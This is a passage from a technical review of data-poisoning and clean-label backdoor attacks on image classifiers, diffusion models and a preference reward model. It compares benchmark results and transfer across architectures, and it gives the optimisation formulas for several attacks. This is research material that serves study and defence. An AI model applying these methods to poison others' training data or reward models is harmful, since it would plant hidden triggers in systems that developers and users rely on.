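By then researchers had tested these attacks under such different conditions that the results were hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) first rebuilt four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. One of the four attacks was the label-consistent backdoor of Turner and colleagues, in the version that uses adversarial perturbations rather than a GAN. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, each from 100 trials.

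| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Data augmentation, normalisation and the SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor trained on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
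| Victim architecture different from the surrogate's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

The original experiments let both attacks change images substantially. Feature collision had no hard limit on pixel changes, and one poisoned "cat" was unrecognisable. The convex polytope attack could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255. With a limit of 8, the convex polytope attack still did well, but feature collision nearly stopped working.

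The row on data augmentation combines several changes. With the Adam optimiser, augmentation and normalisation cut the success rate of feature collision to 42 percent and that of the convex polytope attack to 37 percent. Switching to SGD then made little difference to feature collision but weakened the polytope attack further. The paper gives the polytope attack's rate as 19.09 percent in the main text and 12 percent in the appendix, a large drop in either case. The label-consistent backdoor fell to 1 percent, which fits Turner and colleagues' own finding that flips and crops disable a trigger in a single corner.

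The hidden trigger's 18 percent success rate on ResNet-18 seems to come from poisons made on ResNet-18 itself, because when Schwarzschild and colleagues made the poisons on their AlexNet variant and tried them on ResNet-18 in a separate test, only 2 percent succeeded. If so, the fall from 69 to 18 percent occurred because ResNet-18 is harder to poison in this way, even for an attacker who has the right architecture, and the mismatch between architectures accounts for the further fall to 2 percent. Feature collision succeeded 4 percent of the time in both tests, so it apparently barely works on ResNet-18 even with a matching surrogate, and its results can't show much about transfer to that network.

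The label-consistent backdoor in the last row is the exception. But its surrogate and victim were both ResNets, differing in width, so its 86 percent is weak evidence about unrelated architectures.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a common test. The attacker has a ResNet-18 feature extractor, may change pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 in 25 of 2,500 training images, and faces either that same extractor or two unfamiliar ones, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 percent of the time on the known extractor and 8.5 percent on the unfamiliar ones, where no attack reached 10 percent. Some of the successes on unfamiliar extractors could be ordinary errors. The models had clean accuracies of roughly 75 to 80 percent, so if their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2 or 3 percent of targets would land in the attacker's class without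 any poison. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 100 percent of the time on the known extractor and 10.5 percent on the unfamiliar ones.

Using several architectures as surrogates made both attacks much more successful on the supposedly unfamiliar extractors. With 250 poisons, which is every training image in one class, feature collision's success rate rose from 17 to 69 percent, and the convex polytope attack's rose from 5 to 37 percent. Feature collision did better here, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues had found. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues don't specify which architectures were in the ensemble. If it included VGG11 and MobileNetV2, the victims were not unfamiliar.

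### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that some of these attacks are strong when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on the 2021 benchmark without any defence before testing a method of cleaning the data. Feature collision succeeded in 15 to 35 percent of 20 trials, depending on the size of the pixel changes, and Bullseye Polytope in 95 to 100 percent. Both attacks used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had the exact feature extractor that the victim would fine-tune. When the victim trained a VGG-16 from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 30 percent of the time. The 2021 figure for training from scratch was 44 percent, but with 20 and 25 trials the difference could be chance.

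These tests don't measure transfer across architectures. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise give the attacker the victim's architecture, and they cite the 2021 benchmark for the claim that attacks through surrogates lose much of their strength. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes feature collision as needing full access to the victim model, though it covers many other attacks that don't.

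 One of these is StingRay, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a clean-label method that generalises across several network architectures.

Xu and colleagues' results show that an average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. They ran 900 attacks on 100 pictures of aeroplanes, testing each attack eight times, using the Witches' Brew method described below. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17 percent succeeded in less than 40 percent of them. Pictures that a clean network classified consistently throughout training were harder to attack. If a comparison between architectures uses different targets for each, or only a few targets, a network could therefore appear vulnerable just because its targets were easy.

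### Working through the training process

Feature collision and the polytope attacks rely on the victim's features roughly matching the surrogate's. Two attacks from 2020 do not rely on this match. They still use surrogates to change pixels, but select the changes by their effect on training.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate a short stretch of the victim's training. Starting from surrogate weights $\theta_0$, they take two ordinary training steps on the clean images $X_c$ and poisons $X_p$, and then adjust the poisons to reduce the error on the attacker's goal:

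$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta_0)$$

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta_1)$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x_t, y_{adv};\, \theta_2)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is low when the network gives the target $x_t$ the attacker's label $y_{adv}$. This approximates the nested optimisation problem behind targeted poisoning with little computation, whereas solving the inner problem in full would take a whole training run. Poisons made with one surrogate fitted that network's current weights too closely, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights.

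With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40 to 90 percent of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision scored zero in the same setting. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features of a fine-tuned network, the MetaPoison images did not collide with the target or even lie among the images of the target's class, so the attack evidently works in some way other than feature collision.

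Huang and colleagues also tested poisons made on one architecture by training other architectures on them. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on the other two networks, VGG13 and a six-layer convolutional network. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Transfer between two architectures therefore depends on which of them is the surrogate. They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML service, which hides its architecture from users, and got success rates above 15 percent with as little as 0.5 percent of the data poisoned.

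Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights towards the wrong answer. The attacker can't do that in a clean-label attack, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in a similar direction. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and $g_p$ the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attack minimises

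$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. The calculation needs only one trained surrogate, whose weights stay fixed. It covers the parameters of all layers, whereas feature collision uses only the activations of the last hidden layer.

Data augmentation also reduced this attack's success rate, from 100 to 32.5 percent in one test. Applying random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons while making them brought it back up to 91 percent.

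Geiping and colleagues then ran the 2021 benchmark's test for networks trained from scratch, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

With a single surrogate, Schwarzschild and colleagues report the same figures for ResNet-18 and VGG11, but 25 percent for MobileNetV2. In both versions, the attack transfers partly to MobileNetV2, which resembles ResNet-18, and hardly at all to VGG11.

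An ensemble of four ResNet-18 surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11, so more surrogates alone were not enough. Adding VGG11 surrogates raised the success rate on VGG11 from 8 to 35 percent. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the same poisoned dataset can generalise across architectures, and one set of files did work on all three. But all three were among the surrogates, so the result shows that an attacker can cover several known architectures at once. It does not show how well the poisons would work on a fourth.

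Geiping and colleagues also tested ImageNet poisons on Cloud AutoML, using a ResNet-18 to make them for a single target. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. Because there was only one target, this shows that poisons can transfer to a hidden architecture, but not how often they do.

### When the victim uses the same features

Poisons don't have to transfer if the attacker and the victim use the same feature extractor. This is realistic, because many developers build on the same published networks. Bullseye Polytope's success rates of 95 to 100 percent in the tests by Han and colleagues come from this situation. Such an attack could affect many separate models, but because they were built on the same network, not because the poisons work on any architecture.

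*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends feature collision from image classifiers to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the output of text-to-image generators. The attacker changes each pixel value of an image by at most 8 out of 255, so that the image's features in the reward model move towards those of a chosen target image, and then pairs it with a worse-looking picture. Annotators who honestly pick the better picture give the altered one the label that the attacker wants. In a blind test with 120 pairs and three annotators per pair, they preferred the altered image 91.67 percent of the time. When the attacker used the target image itself, they preferred it in only 70.83 percent of pairs. The alteration therefore gets past human annotators, but the features are matched in a particular reward model and may not match if a developer uses a different one.

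## Learning a trigger inside a diffusion model

InvLBA, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, changes a latent code inside Stable Diffusion and uses a surrogate classifier to determine the change. It works in a latent space, as does blending images with a GAN, but blending needs no surrogate model. Feature matching also relies on a surrogate, but it edits only pixels.

The attack targets generative data augmentation, in which someone with few training pictures uses an image generator to make variations of them and trains on both. Xiang and colleagues made four variations of each original. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10-S, has 100 photographs per class, so the victim trains on 500 images per class, or 5,000 in total. The attacker alters about 100 of the generated images in one class and leaves the labels and the original photographs unchanged.

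### From a photograph to a poisoned variation

To make an ordinary variation, Stable Diffusion encodes the photograph into a latent code $z_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ sets how much of the photograph remains at step $t$. The model then removes the noise step by step and decodes the result, filling in some details differently from the original. InvLBA interrupts this process at an intermediate step and changes the noisy code:

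$$z_t' = (1+w)\,z_t + b$$

The values of $w$ and $b$ are the same for every picture, so they act as a fixed trigger, like a sticker. But $w$ multiplies the code, so the visible effect depends on the picture. Xiang and colleagues chose an intermediate step because the rough layout already exists by then, and the remaining denoising steps tend to smooth over traces of the change.

To find $w$ and $b$, the attacker starts from random values, applies the change to original photographs from all classes, and feeds the resulting images to a surrogate classifier $h$ whose weights stay fixed. The attacker then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}(h(x'), c)$, where $x'$ is the changed image and $c$ is the target class. The goal is for $h$ to classify every changed image as $c$, whatever its original class.

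This adjustment needs gradients, and they would have to pass back through every remaining denoising step, which the usual procedure doesn't support. InvLBA therefore jumps to the end in a single step. Stable Diffusion contains a network $\psi$ that estimates the noise in a code, and putting this estimate into the mixing formula and solving for the clean code gives

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t' - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\psi(z_t', t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

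The decoder turns $\hat{z}_0$ into a rough image for the surrogate, and gradients can pass back through this short chain to $w$ and $b$.

After training the trigger, the attacker encodes a photograph from class $c$, adds noise and applies the trigger. A limit $\rho$ then keeps every number in the code within a fixed distance of its old value. The model runs all the remaining denoising steps and decodes the image, which keeps its correct label. The surrogate evaluated one-step estimates made without the limit, so its outputs are only an approximate guide to the final poisons.

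To check whether people would notice the change, Xiang and colleagues showed 20 participants groups of five generated images and asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group. The participants picked the wrong image 80.2 percent of the time, compared with the 80 percent expected from guessing.

The trigger at test time is also a latent change. Xiang and colleagues define attack success with the same function that they apply to the training images, so the attacker has to run each test image through Stable Diffusion and change its latent code. Nobody can therefore activate the backdoor by sticking something on a real object. The GAN method, by contrast, used an ordinary pixel pattern as its trigger.

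The victim is also less likely to learn traces of the generative model instead of the trigger, as it might have with Zhang and colleagues' denoising autoencoder. With InvLBA, every class contains clean pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the fact that a picture is generated doesn't predict the attacker's class.

### Why pixel triggers weaken on generated images

Xiang and colleagues moved to latent space because adding triggers to generated images mostly weakened existing clean-label attacks. The average success rate of COMBAT, which trains a network to produce faint pixel triggers, fell from 22.7 to 7.9 percent across six datasets. The average for Narcissus, which optimises a single faint pattern, fell from 25.3 to 18.4 percent.

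Xiang and colleagues base their explanation on Yu and colleagues' upper bound on backdoor failures. The bound grows with the victim's training error and the flexibility of the network, and shrinks as the number of poisoned images rises. It also depends on how similar the trigger looks on different classes, whether the victim reacts to the trigger the same way with and without a picture behind it, and how confidently a clean network still recognises the target class when the trigger is present. Xiang and colleagues argue that only this last quantity depends on whether the pictures are natural or generated. They call it adversarial perturbation sensitivity and measured it on two datasets. A high value means the pictures are still easy to classify without the trigger.

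| Images and attack | ImageNet-10-S | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images, pixel attack | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Generated images, pixel attack | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generated images, InvLBA | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Sensitivity can't be the main thing that separates strong attacks from weak ones. The explanation does fit ImageNet-10-S, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where sensitivity rises from 0.33 to 0.45 on generated images and COMBAT's success falls from 41 to 15 percent. But on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, sensitivity hardly changes and COMBAT's success still falls from 18 to 4 percent. InvLBA's sensitivity on ImageNet-10-S is also higher than that of pixel attacks on natural images, yet InvLBA succeeds far more often than any of them.

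The argument itself also has problems. A looser upper bound allows more failures but doesn't cause them. The condition on the victim's response to the trigger is also an average over images, so using generated images could change it too.

The training objective even seems to conflict with the theory. InvLBA trains the trigger to make the surrogate more confident of class $c$, whereas the bound favours a trigger that makes a clean network less confident of it. The measured values of 0.38 and 0.23 suggest that the limit $\rho$ and the remaining denoising steps undo much of the push towards $c$, but Xiang and colleagues don't discuss the conflict.

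### Results when the architectures match

In the main experiments, the surrogate and the victim are both ResNet-18 on the three datasets commonly used in backdoor research, and both ResNet-50 on the other three. Xiang and colleagues call using the same architecture reasonable because many vision models share similar backbones. InvLBA succeeded 71.74 percent of the time on average, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Its success rate was near 98 percent on CIFAR-10-S and on CelebA-S, a set of celebrity faces, but only 40 percent on Cars, which has 196 classes.

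The best competitor was Narcissus without generated images, at 25.3 percent. The claimed improvement of 46.43 percent is the difference from that figure in percentage points. The attack of Turner and colleagues fell from 2.4 percent without generated images to 1.8 percent with them.

These baselines are surprisingly weak, probably in large part because the datasets are small. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran some of the same attacks on all of CIFAR-10. COMBAT succeeded 93 percent of the time with 2.5 percent of the training set poisoned. Xiang and colleagues measured only 11 percent for it on CIFAR-10-S, with 2 percent of the training set poisoned and nearly the same limit on pixel changes. The poisoned shares are similar, but they amount to 1,250 images in CIFAR-10 and only 20 in CIFAR-10-S. Turner's attack was at a further disadvantage because its hardened surrogate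 had to learn from the same tiny dataset. InvLBA clearly works better with little data, but the comparison doesn't show how large its lead would be on a full-sized dataset.

Xiang and colleagues also don't report how the same victim network, trained only on clean images, labels the triggered test set. That control would settle whether the trigger works without poisoning. InvLBA tunes the trigger until a clean surrogate predicts class $c$, so some triggered test pictures might get the attacker's label from a clean network too. In their discussion of the theory, Xiang and colleagues even rely on the surrogate giving that label almost every time. However, in the sensitivity figures, a clean network is only 38 percent confident of class $c$ on triggered pictures that really belong to it, so it seems unlikely to choose $c$ for most triggered pictures of other classes.

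### Transfer to three other architectures

For the transfer test, Xiang and colleagues made the poisons with a ResNet-18 surrogate and trained three different networks on them: MobileNetV2, which is a compact convolutional network, VGG13, and a vision transformer called ViT-Small. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 (matched) | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small | Average of the three new victims |
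|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.3 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.4 | 70.3 | 84.2 | 50.0 | 68.2 |
| CelebA-S | 97.6 | 76.3 | 91.1 | 98.2 | 88.5 |

The attack kept most of its strength. The lowest result, 50 percent for the transformer on ImageNet-10-S, is still well above the roughly 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten classes. Two results are higher than in the matched case: VGG13 on ImageNet-10-S by 12 points, and the transformer on CelebA-S by less than one point.

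How much weaker InvLBA gets on a new network doesn't depend simply on how different that network is from the surrogate, ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 is arguably the network in the group most similar to ResNet-18, yet it has the lowest average, 74 percent, against 78 for the transformer and 84 for VGG13. With Witches' Brew the order was reversed, and MobileNetV2 was much easier to poison than VGG11.

The reason for the low scores can't be determined from the table. A low score could mean that the trigger is too closely fitted to ResNet-18, or that the victim is hard to poison with any trigger of this kind. A second set of poisons, made with the victim's own architecture as surrogate, would help separate the two explanations. If a transformer surrogate also gave about 50 percent on ImageNet-10-S, the mismatch would not have lowered the score. If it gave 90, the mismatch would account for most of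 the gap. Xiang and colleagues don't report these runs. They also don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so small differences mean little. They left out Caltech-101, Cars and Pets, the datasets on which the attack was weakest even with matching architectures.

InvLBA's design doesn't make it independent of architecture, since the gradients that shape $w$ and $b$ come from one particular classifier. It still transfers rather well to other architectures, though its strength varies by 34 points among the new victims on ImageNet-10-S alone. The missing clean-network control also matters here, because an edit that makes a clean ResNet-18 predict class $c$ may do the same to a clean VGG13. In that case, some of the measured transfer would come from the edit acting as an adversarial example at test time, not from the poison.

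The paper's theory also uses a surrogate. Xiang and colleagues prove a bound on the victim's error on clean images, assuming that some setting of the victim's weights makes its outputs nearly the same as the surrogate's. They note that the difference can be exactly zero if the two models are the same. For other cases they appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that suitable networks can approximate a wide class of functions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on the poisoned data will find the right weights. The bound concerns clean accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor transfers.

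### Generative models that pass on the poison

InvLBA uses an unmodified Stable Diffusion and edits codes one picture at a time. Data-Chain Backdoor instead has the attacker modify the generative model, publish it, and let other people make the poisoned pictures. Lu and colleagues add a pixel trigger to the training pictures of one class and train a diffusion model on them. When someone later asks the model for golf balls with an ordinary prompt, it produces correctly labelled pictures that carry the trigger, and a classifier trained on them learns the backdoor.

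On CIFAR-10, they trained a diffusion model from scratch and then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the 96.8 percent achieved by poisoning the real images directly. Finer triggers were less effective through the diffusion model, with success rates falling from 97.7 to 75.0 percent for COMBAT and from 98.8 to 63.3 percent for Narcissus.

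Latent diffusion models make this harder still. The autoencoder discards fine detail when it compresses the picture, and the denoising steps treat a delicate pattern as more noise to remove. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures with COMBAT triggers, the downstream attack succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. They raised this to 46.5 percent with three changes:

- They trained the trigger to survive blurring and averaged it over many pictures, so that the model had a single, smoother pattern to learn.
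- They penalised the model for treating clean and triggered pictures alike.
- They trained it on clean pictures of the other classes as well. Without this, the trigger leaked into those classes, where it no longer predicted anything, and success fell to 0.2 percent.

The test triggers in the fine-tuning experiments were also stronger than the ones in training, so 46.5 percent is a somewhat generous figure.

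This loss of detail differs from the problem Xiang and colleagues describe. Their competitors stamp the trigger on a finished picture, so no autoencoder or denoiser can blur it afterwards.

Lu and colleagues provide no controlled test across architectures. Their main classifiers, a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on ImageNet pictures, belong to the same family. The closest they come is an experiment with CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. They froze CLIP and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using pictures from the same type of CIFAR-10 generator. The wave pattern then succeeded up to 60.3 percent of the time. The training method and the mix of data changed along with the network, so the fall from 99.6 percent can't be attributed to architecture.

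Aiken, Branco and colleagues (*TEMPO-Diffusion*, 2026) also publish a poisoned diffusion model, but theirs produces the poison only some of the time. In many earlier attacks on diffusion models, the attacker had to insert a pattern into the random noise from which generation starts, which isn't possible on someone else's computer. Aiken and colleagues use a 4 by 4 pixel pattern, small enough that random noise sometimes resembles it. They also tie the pattern to one stretch of the denoising process, so the model behaves normally before that stretch. Patterns placed at the beginning or in the middle of the process worked much better than those near the end.

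In the version with correct labels, between 9 and 12 percent of the generated pictures in the chosen class contained a magenta square. A ResNet-50 trained on the generated data then gave the answer the attacker wanted on test pictures with the square 96 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 28 percent on German traffic signs, and 64 percent on American and Canadian ones. Models trained on clean data did so 12, 4 and 2 percent of the time, so the poison is clearly responsible here. With a faster generation method, which ordinary users may well prefer, the ResNet-50's rates fell to 49, 18 and 29 percent.

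Aiken and colleagues also tried to make the square affect only one class, but it misled the classifiers on other classes too. They conclude that the method isn't yet suitable for attacks on a single class.

Making the poison required no classifier, and the square is a plain pixel trigger, so by construction the samples don't depend on a classifier's architecture. But every downstream classifier was a ResNet-50, so the experiments don't show whether the poison transfers across architectures. The diffusion model also works directly on pixels, so even successful transfer wouldn't support a claim about latent codes.

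### VagueGAN's changes to pixels

Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, describe their method as latent-space poisoning. The formula for a poisoned image is

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \delta,\,-1,\,1), \qquad \delta = P(x, z_p)$$

where a network $P$ computes the change $\delta$ from the image $x$ and a random vector $z_p$ of 32 numbers. The vector makes the change vary from one run to the next, but the attacker adds the change to the pixels. Nobody encodes the image and edits its code.

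The target is an image generator that turns one picture into another. To check for a backdoor, Faisal and Jhuma put a small square in the corner of the input and measure the average change in the same corner of the output. The change is 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1 percent of the full range. Because the generator works from an input picture, some of the square can easily show up in the output without a backdoor. They report no comparison with a clean generator, so the measurement doesn't establish that the poisoning did anything.

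Faisal and Jhuma also report that the poison transfers to Stable Diffusion. They extracted outlines from the poisoned generator's pictures and used them to guide Stable Diffusion, but they only showed the resulting images and did not measure an effect. Because they trained no victim classifier, VagueGAN provides no evidence on whether latent poisons work across classifier architectures, despite its title and vocabulary.

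### Naturally occurring features as triggers

The best cross-architecture results in this group come from an attack that leaves every training image unchanged. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine a dishonest annotator who can change a few labels and nothing else. The annotator chooses a feature that some images already have, such as a colour cast, and relabels the images in which it is strongest. The hard part is finding a feature that a network will learn from very few examples without getting worse at its normal task.

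Their tool for this, C-InfoGAN, is a GAN with a one-bit latent code $c$. (This $c$ is a switch and not the target class.) The generator $G$ takes a real picture $x$, its label $y$ and the code, and produces a new version $\hat{x} = G(x, c, y)$. A discriminator $D$ checks whether the result looks real, and a third network $Q$ tries to tell from the result whether the code was 0 or 1. Together they solve

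$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x},y))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \hat{x}, y)]$$

The first two terms train the generator to make realistic pictures, and the last trains it to make the two settings of the switch easy to tell apart. The generator can do both by using the code to control some natural variation. In practice this was mostly colour, or stroke thickness in handwritten digits.

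The attacker then uses $Q$ to score the real training pictures from the other classes, and relabels the highest-scoring ones as the target class. At test time, the attacker passes a picture and its true label through the generator with the switch at 1. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1 percent of the pictures outside the target class, about 45 of 45,000, gave a success rate of 98.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, the same share gave 45.9 percent, and relabelling 1 percent gave 96.7 percent. The labels are wrong, so this isn't a clean-label attack.

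Xu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet18, a VGG11, an EfficientNet-B0 (another compact convolutional network) and a vision transformer on data poisoned at the 1 percent rate. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for all four on every dataset they tested. On CIFAR-10, success rates were all close to 100 percent, too high to reveal differences between architectures. CIFAR-100 is more informative, because success rates stayed between 93.0 and 96.7 percent although clean accuracy ranged from 53 percent for EfficientNet-B0 to 84 percent for the transformer. A test at the 0.1 percent rate would be harder, since even the default victim model learned the CIFAR-100 trigger less than half the time at that rate.

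They also compared C-InfoGAN with FLIP, an earlier attack that changes labels using a surrogate. With a PreActResNet surrogate and 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, FLIP succeeded only 3.4 percent of the time on the transformer. C-InfoGAN succeeded 100 percent of the time with 1 percent of the data poisoned. The two attacks also use different triggers, so the gap isn't entirely due to the surrogate.

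Another experiment tests more directly why the trigger carries over. When Xu and colleagues removed the discriminator and only limited the size of the pixel changes, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100 to 9 percent. They suggest that the generator then found changes that fooled $Q$ but not the victim. Requiring realistic images apparently makes the generator less likely to exploit the quirks of a single network.

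C-InfoGAN needs no surrogate of the victim, but it doesn't quite meet the strict definition of independence by construction, because the attacker uses scores from a classifier, $Q$, to choose which labels to change. $Q$ sorts pictures by the latent code rather than by what they show, but a different design for $Q$ might still pick out different pictures.

Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on attack success that holds for any victim:

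$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of pictures like the relabelled ones that the victim fails to give the attacker's label, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the triggered test pictures differ as a group from those pictures. The formula has no term for architecture, but $\delta$ depends on what the victim has learned, which can vary between architectures. The bound may also guarantee very little in practice, because the triggered pictures cluster much more tightly than the relabelled ones in the paper's plots, which suggests that $\epsilon$ is not small.

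In their AAAI 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that tests on four architectures showed the method to be "architecture-agnostic". In a later, extended version, they kept the results but withdrew that conclusion, writing that the tests do "not imply invariance to every possible victim architecture".

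## Changing an image's semantic code to make it unlearnable

Like InvLBA, DiffUE edits a latent code and tunes the edit on a surrogate classifier, but it has no trigger. It makes unlearnable examples, which owners can use to protect the pictures they post online. Meerza and colleagues, who published the method in July 2026, measure its effect by the victim model's accuracy on clean test images, where lower accuracy means better protection.

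These results are easier to interpret than InvLBA's because the test images are unedited. The edits can't fool the victim model at test time as an adversarial example would, so any loss of accuracy has to come from training.

### Noise that makes pictures too easy

DiffUE builds on error-minimising noise, a way of making pictures unlearnable by changing their pixels. The noise makes pictures very easy to classify, whereas clean-label backdoors work better with pictures that are hard to classify. Networks learn least from pictures they already classify confidently, so if the noise makes a network 99.9 percent confident that a picture shows a bird, the network learns almost nothing more from it about what birds look like.

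Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, write the problem as two minimisations of the same loss:

$$\min_\theta \ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The owner alternates between training the surrogate's weights $\theta$ and adjusting the noise $\delta_i$ on each picture $x_i$, so that the correct label $y_i$ becomes steadily easier for the surrogate to predict. The noise can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, which is usually 8 out of 255.

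The noise works if the victim lowers its loss by learning to recognise the noise patterns before it learns to recognise birds. The low loss on the surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because the victim starts from its own random weights, with a high loss.

In an experiment that supports this, Ren and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 picture the noise made for a different picture of the same class. Accuracy rose from 16 to 31 percent, still far below the 94 percent that a network reaches when trained on clean data. Most of the effect therefore comes from patterns shared by the pictures of a class, but some depends on matching the noise to the individual picture.

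Error-minimising noise fails if the victim first trains without labels. Ren and colleagues tested this with SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features reached 89.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0 percent when all the data were clean.

To protect against both kinds of training, they combined SimCLR's loss with a term that makes the noise patterns easy to sort by class:

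$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

For $M$ classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s noise patterns from their mean, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$. Accuracy fell to 10.7 percent after ordinary training and to 52.4 percent after SimCLR. Noise made for CIFAR-10 also protected a dataset of photographed house numbers, where accuracy was about 10 percent. The title refers to these two kinds of transfer, between training methods and between datasets, and not to transfer across architectures.

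### How DiffUE edits the code

DiffUE replaces the pixel noise with a change to a latent code. It uses a pretrained diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into two codes. An encoder $E$ produces the semantic code $z_{sem}$, 512 numbers that represent the overall content. The code for fine detail, $x_T$, comes from running the denoising process backwards until the image looks like noise.

The decoder $D$ starts from $x_T$ and removes the noise in steps, each guided by $z_{sem}$. Decoding is deterministic, so the same $x_T$ and $z_{sem}$ always give the same picture. With the encoder, the owner also avoids the slow search for a code that a GAN requires.

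The owner leaves $x_T$ alone and looks for a change $z_\delta$ to the semantic code:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|z_\delta\|_p \le \rho} \ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(D(E(x) + z_\delta,\, x_T)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This is the objective for error-minimising noise with the decoder placed between the change and the surrogate $g_\theta$, a ResNet-18. The owner first trains the surrogate for a number of steps, so that it reacts to pictures roughly as a real network would in the course of training. The owner then adjusts the code by projected gradient descent:

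$$z_\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\rho\big(z_\delta - \eta\, \text{sign}(\nabla_{z_\delta}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient shows how each of the 512 numbers affects the loss. Each number moves by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\rho$ brings any change that exceeds the radius $\rho$ back within it. Meerza and colleagues took ten such steps for each update of the surrogate and stopped once the surrogate classified more than 99 percent of the training pictures correctly. Decoding the changed code gives the picture the owner posts.

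No simple formula converts a radius in the semantic code into a limit on pixel changes. Meerza and colleagues therefore changed 50 of the 512 numbers in the codes of 2,000 pictures per dataset and measured how much the pixels changed. They chose a radius of 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.35 for ImageNet. They say these radii correspond to a maximum pixel change of 4 out of 255, which is half the limit they set for the pixel methods.

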